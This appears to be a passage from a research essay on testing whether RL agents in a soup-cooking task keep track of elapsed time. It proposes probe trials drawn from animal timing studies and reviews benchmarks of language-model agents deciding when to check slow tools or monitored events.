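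The timer does worst here. If everything else takes 12 steps, the timer's return is 0.76 and the constant checker's is 0.88. The random checker that resembles the LSTM agents checks on about 70 per cent of steps, so it would take the soup at step 1.4 on average. A real timer trained on 24 steps would leave the soup for about 20 steps.

One episode is often enough to rule out random checking. An agent that checks with probability one half on each step gets through 14 steps without a check once in 16,384 episodes. An agent that checks on only a tenth of steps does so in 23 per cent of episodes, but five such episodes in a row would happen about once in 1,600 tries (own calculation). If the agent being tested always takes its most probable action, the five episodes need to start from different positions, because otherwise it repeats the same behaviour.

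This probe adds no information if every check in ordinary episodes has been logged. Until its first check, the agent observes what it would observe if the soup were still cooking, so it takes the soup at the step where it would otherwise have made its first failed check. The probe is useful when the log holds only collection times, and it also avoids disputes about which run of checks should count.

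It is also sensitive to stray checks. If a good timer has a 2 per cent chance of checking at each step before step 15, it will take the soup early in a quarter of episodes. Making the soup ready at step 5 or step 10 reduces this problem, since stray checks before that step no longer end the episode. The coin-flip checker then takes the soup at step 6 or 11 on average, while the timer still takes it at about step 15.

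### Soup that is late

A longer cooking time provides new information because ordinary episodes show almost nothing of what the agent does after D. Suppose the agent trained with a cooking time of 18 steps and the oven now needs 30. The timer can't detect the change in advance, so it still starts checking at step 15 and continues until the soup comes out. The coin-flip checker's final run now begins near step 30, and the regular poller's begins between steps 30 and 35.

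The first-check time therefore separates these agents here, though it can't in ordinary episodes. It depends on the oven if the agent is checking at random or at intervals, and on the training if the agent has learned a duration. The constant checker's score also doesn't change, but it stays at zero.

An agent that really is timing might still miss a check during the 15 extra steps. If it checks on 95 per cent of steps once it has started, it will get to step 30 without a miss in fewer than half of its runs, and the rule will place the start of checking too late in the others. The plot of how often the agent checks at each elapsed step avoids this problem, since it should still rise at about step 15.

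Pednekar and colleagues tested their bisection agents on durations not used in training, but did not test their fixed-interval agents this way. Doing so would take little extra work, because they saved the trained networks.

A related experiment, in *Recalibrating timing behavior via expected covariance between temporal cues*, tested whether changing the waiting times rats had learned for some cues would also shift their response time for another. The rats first learned a separate waiting time for each of several cues. The experimenters then removed one cue for a while and, in some conditions, changed the waiting times for the others. When the missing cue returned, it appeared only on unrewarded trials, so the rats got no feedback about when to respond to it.

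A single agent could be trained with two oven colours, one for 6 steps and one for 18. If retraining one colour also moves the start for the other, the two durations share some mechanism. Using one agent for both durations would also rule out the possibility that separately trained agents had each learned a different rate of random checking.

### Soup that never comes

The standard animal version of these probes, the peak procedure, includes some trials without a reward. *Isolating the delay component of impulsive choice in adolescent rats* used this procedure without penalizing early responses, much as in the soup kitchen. The first lever press after 11 seconds earned sweetened water. At first, a light came on when the reward was available. The experimenters then removed the light, and finally mixed in trials with the reward disabled. On such trials, animals typically respond more and more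 often as the usual reward time approaches, then taper off.

The tapering shows that the animal treats the usual time as special. An animal that only grew more impatient as it waited would keep responding faster and faster. The time of the peak is also a better estimate of the learned duration than the start of responding, because the animal may have good reason to start early.

The unrewarded trials have to be long enough to show the decline. In *Opponent regulation of action performance and timing by striatonigral and striatopallidal pathways*, mice that normally got a drop of water every 10 seconds went without for an average of about 40 seconds (30 seconds plus a random extra time). The rats in the recalibration study waited three to four times the longest duration they had learned. For an agent with D = 18, the same multiple would be 54 to 72 steps, well within the 200-step limit.

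But an agent that has never experienced such a trial may not stop checking. Animals in the peak procedure experience many of them. In the mouse study, the trial after three rewards in a row had a 60 per cent chance of being unrewarded, and the experimenters had to halve this for mice that struggled to learn. *Modeling Interval Timing by Recurrent Neural Nets* reports 40 daily training sessions for rats that learned to wait 5 seconds after a tone and 30 seconds after a flashing light.

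This experience gives an animal grounds for stopping. Suppose soup fails to come in 30 per cent of episodes, and the agent estimates the usual time as 18 steps, with a standard deviation of 2. The chance that soup will come is 70 per cent when the onion goes in. If none has come, the chance falls to 54 per cent when the agent's clock reads 18, 27 per cent at 20 and 5 per cent at 22 (own calculation). An agent whose soup always came in training should put the chance at 100 per cent however late it gets, so it should keep checking.

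Researchers could retrain the agent with some episodes in which the soup never comes. Without a penalty for failed checks, though, the agent would still have no reason to stop checking, since a useless check late in the episode earns the same reward as idling. A tiny penalty for each failed check would give it one, but would also change the reward that makes the soup task interesting. For agents trained in the ordinary way, it is therefore safer to use this probe only to see when checking rises, and not to treat the lack of a later decline as a sign of poor timing.

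A frozen agent might also start checking again after it has stopped, which animals rarely do. If a soup agent keeps time with a cycle, like the oscillations in the agent that marked video frames, it might stop checking after step 18 and start again near step 36. This second burst would point to a cycling clock, because a counter would keep rising.

### Interfering with the clock

Trials in which the soup is ready at once or late can expose agents that check at random or at intervals, but an agent that times the soup by walking a fixed route behaves just like one that keeps time in its memory. To tell these two apart, an experimenter has to interfere with the agent's memory or movement.

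To reset the memory, researchers replace the network's memory state at step 8 of cooking with the one it had when the oven came on. If elapsed time is in that state, an agent that normally starts at step 15 should start at about step 23. If the agent reads the time from its position alone, it should still start at step 15. Setting the memory to all zeros would be a worse test, because zeros normally mean that the episode has just begun, when the agent has no onion and the oven is off. Restoring the oven-on state is the reverse of the earlier proposal to move the clock forward by inserting a later state, and it needs the same control for disruption from the swap.

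Researchers can test for a movement clock by putting the agent beside the oven and turning every attempted move into a wait. A feedforward agent that depends on its position will then be stuck at one point of its routine, so it will either check at once or never. A recurrent agent with the time in its memory should still start checking at step 15. If it attempts its usual moves, stays in place and still checks on time, it was not using its movements to keep time. Researchers can also move the agent four squares ahead on its route, which should make it check four steps early if it relies on a movement clock.

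Blanking the observation is the only one of these tests that researchers have already run on an agent. The frame-marking agent kept its full reward on a blank video. When Pednekar and colleagues also tested it on several other videos, its reward did not fall steadily as the difference between frames grew, so the content of the frames seems to matter as well as the amount of change. Nobody has similarly shown that a soup agent can still keep time when the picture doesn't change.

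In the kitchen, a blank screen would hide the agent's position and whether it was carrying soup, so the agent might fail for reasons unrelated to time. Repeating the view from beside the oven would disrupt the agent less. The network would receive the same unchanging observation if the agent were held there, and holding it is better because the agent can't move away while its view stays frozen.

The table gives the predictions for an agent trained with D = 18. The coin-flip checker checks on half of all steps and the poller on every sixth. Both the route and the memory-based timer normally lead to a first check at step 15.

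| Probe | Constant checker | Coin-flip checker | Regular poller | Fixed route | Memory-based timer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soup ready at once | Takes it at step 1 | Takes it at step 2 on average | Takes it by step 6 | Takes it at about step 15 | Takes it at about step 15 |
| Soup ready at step 30 | Final run begins at the start | Final run begins near step 30 | Final run begins at steps 30 to 35 | Final run begins at about step 15 if unbroken | Final run begins at about step 15 if unbroken |
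| Soup never ready | Checks throughout | Checks on half of all steps throughout | Checks every sixth step throughout | Depends on what follows the route | Starts at about step 15 and may never stop |
| Memory set back at step 8 | No change | No change | Cycle shifts if memory drives it | No change if position alone keeps the time | Starts at about step 23 |
| Held beside the oven | No change | No change | No change unless the cycle is a walking loop | Checks at once or never | Starts at about step 15 |

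The predictions for the last two probes are the least certain. Holding an agent still or replacing its memory can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the agent may then do something unrelated to its usual strategy. If it still starts on time, that is good evidence that it has a clock the probe did not disturb. If its behaviour is disrupted, the result is harder to interpret because it has many possible causes.

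### When the reward depends on duration

Several Chronocooked tasks reward timing directly. They test capacity, meaning whether a type of network can learn to time when it has to.

For temporal bisection, where the right counter depends on how long the soup cooked, Pednekar and colleagues report how many of the runs that learned to deliver soup also learned to tell short from long:

| Network | Runs that learned delivery | Of these, runs that told short from long |
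| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedforward (CNN) | 100% | 8.3% |
| CTRNN, 125 units | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| CTRNN, 256 units | 97.9% | 93.8% |
| LSTM, 125 units | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 256 units | 100% | 97.9% |

The networks with 8 memory units also told the durations apart in 100 per cent of the runs that learned to deliver. That figure is based on few runs, because only 16.7 per cent of runs with the small CTRNN and 22.2 per cent with the small LSTM learned to deliver.

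The bisection agents were also tested on cooking times between the two they had trained on. These have no right counter, but successful agents sent the shorter ones to the "short" counter and the longer ones to the "long" counter. They switched at a duration at most about 1.2 times the geometric mean of the two trained durations (the square root of their product). In people, the switch point tends to follow the ordinary average, at up to about 0.9 times its value. For trained durations of 3 and 24 steps, those upper values are about 10 steps for agents and 12 for people (own calculation), so an agent could treat an 11-step cook as long and a person could treat it as short.

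Bisection provides only weak evidence of when an agent would choose to check, because the oven visibly switches to "ready". Success also doesn't prove that the network's memory holds the time, because an agent could walk a route while the soup cooks and choose the counter based on where it is when the oven changes.

In the multi-timer task, the first attempt ends the cooking. The oven's appearance shows which of several durations applies, and training adds a new duration each time the agent masters the existing ones. In the exact version, only one step earns the full reward. The lenient version accepts any step after the next shorter duration, up to and including the target. If the durations are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, the agent may take out a 6-step soup at step 5 or 6. An agent that checks constantly would get only the 2-step soup right.

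Which type of network is better at timing depends on how much error the task allows. In the exact version, every CTRNN run failed even with a single duration, whereas 63 per cent of LSTM runs got past that stage. In the lenient version with five durations, 83 per cent of CTRNN runs reached the required performance within the training limit, compared with 42 per cent of LSTM runs.

These results don't show that an agent has one clock that it can reuse for any duration. An agent with such a clock would only have to learn where to stop for each new duration, so learning one should take no longer than learning the one before. In the lenient version, this held for the third and fourth durations. The fifth took on average 29 times as many training steps as the fourth in the CTRNN runs that learned it, and 69 times as many in the LSTM runs.

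A harder task has several ovens that start at different times. The recurrent agents succeeded in 79 per cent of cases with two ovens, but in only about 25 per cent with three. They did best on the oven they had started themselves. Success with two ovens is better evidence for timing in memory than success with one, because an agent that used its route to keep time would need a single route that tracked how long each oven had been on, whatever the gap between their starts.

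Finding that a network can learn to track time when rewarded for it is different from finding that a network does so spontaneously, in part because the two findings concern different networks. Pednekar and colleagues trained new agents for each task, so the large CTRNN's success at bisection doesn't show that a CTRNN trained on the soup task also used elapsed time.

Constant checking doesn't show that an agent is unable to time, either. The agent may belong to a type with excellent timing but have had no need to use it. In the soup task, the large CTRNN agents began their final run at about step 12.5 when D was 18. Their success at bisection suggests that they didn't start then because of a general inability to time.

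A reward for accuracy can also shape the errors that researchers want to study. Deverett and colleagues rewarded an agent if the interval it produced, t_p, was close enough to the interval it had seen, t_s:

|t_p − t_s| < γ(α + βt_s).

Here α is a fixed tolerance, γ sets the overall difficulty, and β makes the tolerance grow with the interval to allow for scalar variability. If the spread of the agent's timing then grows with the interval, part of the reason may be that the reward allows larger errors at longer intervals. The soup task has no such window, so a pattern in the agent's errors there has to come from the network, the training or the layout of the kitchen.

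### Language models that wait for slow tools

An agent built on a large language model can face the oven problem when it runs software. It starts a slow command, such as restarting a service, and has to decide when to check whether the command has finished. In *Learning to Wait*, She, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a cluster of servers with three commands that took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. The agent could sleep for as many seconds as it chose or check the status, which was either "pending" or "done". Its prompt listed how long it had slept and how many times it had checked in earlier episodes.

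In this task, the agent has to choose how long to wait, but it doesn't have to track elapsed time because the computer's sleep function does that. The experiment can therefore show whether the agent has learned how long a command takes, but not whether it has an internal clock.

Checks are not free here. She and colleagues scored each episode as

score = N × exp((T_confirm − T_true) / T_true),

where N is the number of checks, T_true is when the command finished and T_confirm is when the agent found out. Lower is better, and the best possible score is 1. A second check doubles the score. So does a delay of 69 per cent of the command's duration (own calculation), which means that one rather late check beats two perfectly timed ones.

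This favours a long fixed wait. The model Qwen3-next slept for 60 seconds whatever the command, and its scores were competitive. For commands that take exactly 35, 45 and 55 seconds, this policy scores 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1, while checking every 10 seconds scores between 4.6 and 6.6 (own calculation). She and colleagues explain that 60 seconds happened to cover the longest latency, about 55 seconds, and treat the result as a failure to adapt. (They also give 55 seconds as the average for the slowest command. They kept latencies within bounds. Without these, that command would outlast a 60-second sleep nearly a third of the time.)

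Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked more adaptive. They began with long waits and shortened them over the episodes, which She and colleagues take as a sign that the models were calibrating to the commands. But the prompt told every model to begin with a long wait and, after repeated success with a single check, to shorten it slightly, for example by 10 to 20 per cent. A model can follow that rule by doing arithmetic on its last wait. She and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy in the prompt was an expert's heuristic.

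In a longer run, another model, Kimi K2, mistook its own choices for evidence about the system. Its waits for a service restart fell from 90 seconds to 45 over the episodes. In a condensed version of its reasoning, the model took this trend as a sign that the system had become more efficient, and it chose 40 seconds next. The system had not changed, and 40 seconds was below the average restart time.

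She and colleagues kept the latency distributions fixed throughout, so the obvious next test is to change the durations. If restarts suddenly took 15 seconds, the fixed 60-second sleep would score 20. If they took 90 seconds, the agent would find the command still pending at 60 seconds and done at 120, and would score 2.8 (own calculation). A model that had learned the old duration should at first behave as before and then adjust.

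An agent can notice a slowdown more easily than a speedup, because a slower command produces a failed check that appears in the history. After a speedup, the agent sees only that its usual wait was long enough, and it could discover the change only by trying shorter waits. Slow adaptation to faster commands would therefore not mean that the agent learns poorly. Another test could address prior knowledge. GPT-5.1 chose good waits from the outset, presumably because its training text had taught it something about such commands. Swapping the latencies of a command that sounds slow and one that sounds quick would show whether experience could override that knowledge.

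Freezing a language model agent takes an extra step. Its weights stay fixed during these episodes, but it still learns from the growing history in its prompt. To run a true probe trial, researchers would have to leave the trial's result out of that history.

In a related test of newer models, *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 monitoring tasks on simulated websites, such as watching a share price and reporting when it reached a certain level. Agents with a sleep tool slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time or not at all. With GPT-5.4, the median cost of a task was $1.17 with the sleep tool and $0.23 with a tool that watched the page and woke the agent when a condition seemed to be met.

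Stretching the tasks from 10 minutes to as much as 40 raised the median cost with the sleep tool almost exactly fourfold, to $4.65. The cost would rise this much if an agent polled at the same intervals however long the wait, and if each poll cost about the same. But the events came at random times and the agents had no earlier episodes to learn from, so frequent polling here doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 could not have learned a duration.

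SentinelBench also includes 20 tasks in which the event never happens, as in the peak procedure. The agent succeeds if it is still watching at the end. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 95 per cent of these with the page-watching tool but only 70 per cent with the sleep tool, because it sometimes reported that it had found nothing and stopped. In the stretched version, most of its failures with the sleep tool also came from stopping too early. A soup agent that has never encountered a missing soup may have the opposite problem and be unable to stop. Maldaner and colleagues did not teach GPT-5.4 a usual waiting time, so we can't infer one from when it stopped.

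More recent models still have trouble with tasks that unfold over time. *Words to World* (2026) includes 15 household tasks with timing requirements, in which agents have to schedule actions and check their effects while the simulated home keeps changing. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, met all the requirements in 10 tasks, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol models, running in Codex, each did so in 8. With so few tasks, the difference between 10 and 8 means little, and a failure could come from poor planning as easily as from misjudging how long something takes. *AsyncTool* (2026) also found that agents with several tasks in progress did clearly worse when their tools responded late.

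A language-model agent may also have access to a clock. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often failed to account for the time between messages. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), agents could look up the time with a tool. Four models with visible reasoning did so in 93.5 per cent of responses when the user's message gave no date, and in 17.9 per cent when it did. A fifth model used the tool in one of 42 responses to messages without a date. An agent can be punctual by looking up the time, so its punctuality doesn't show whether it has an internal estimate. A changed-duration test should therefore record every look at the clock along with every check, and include some trials without a clock.
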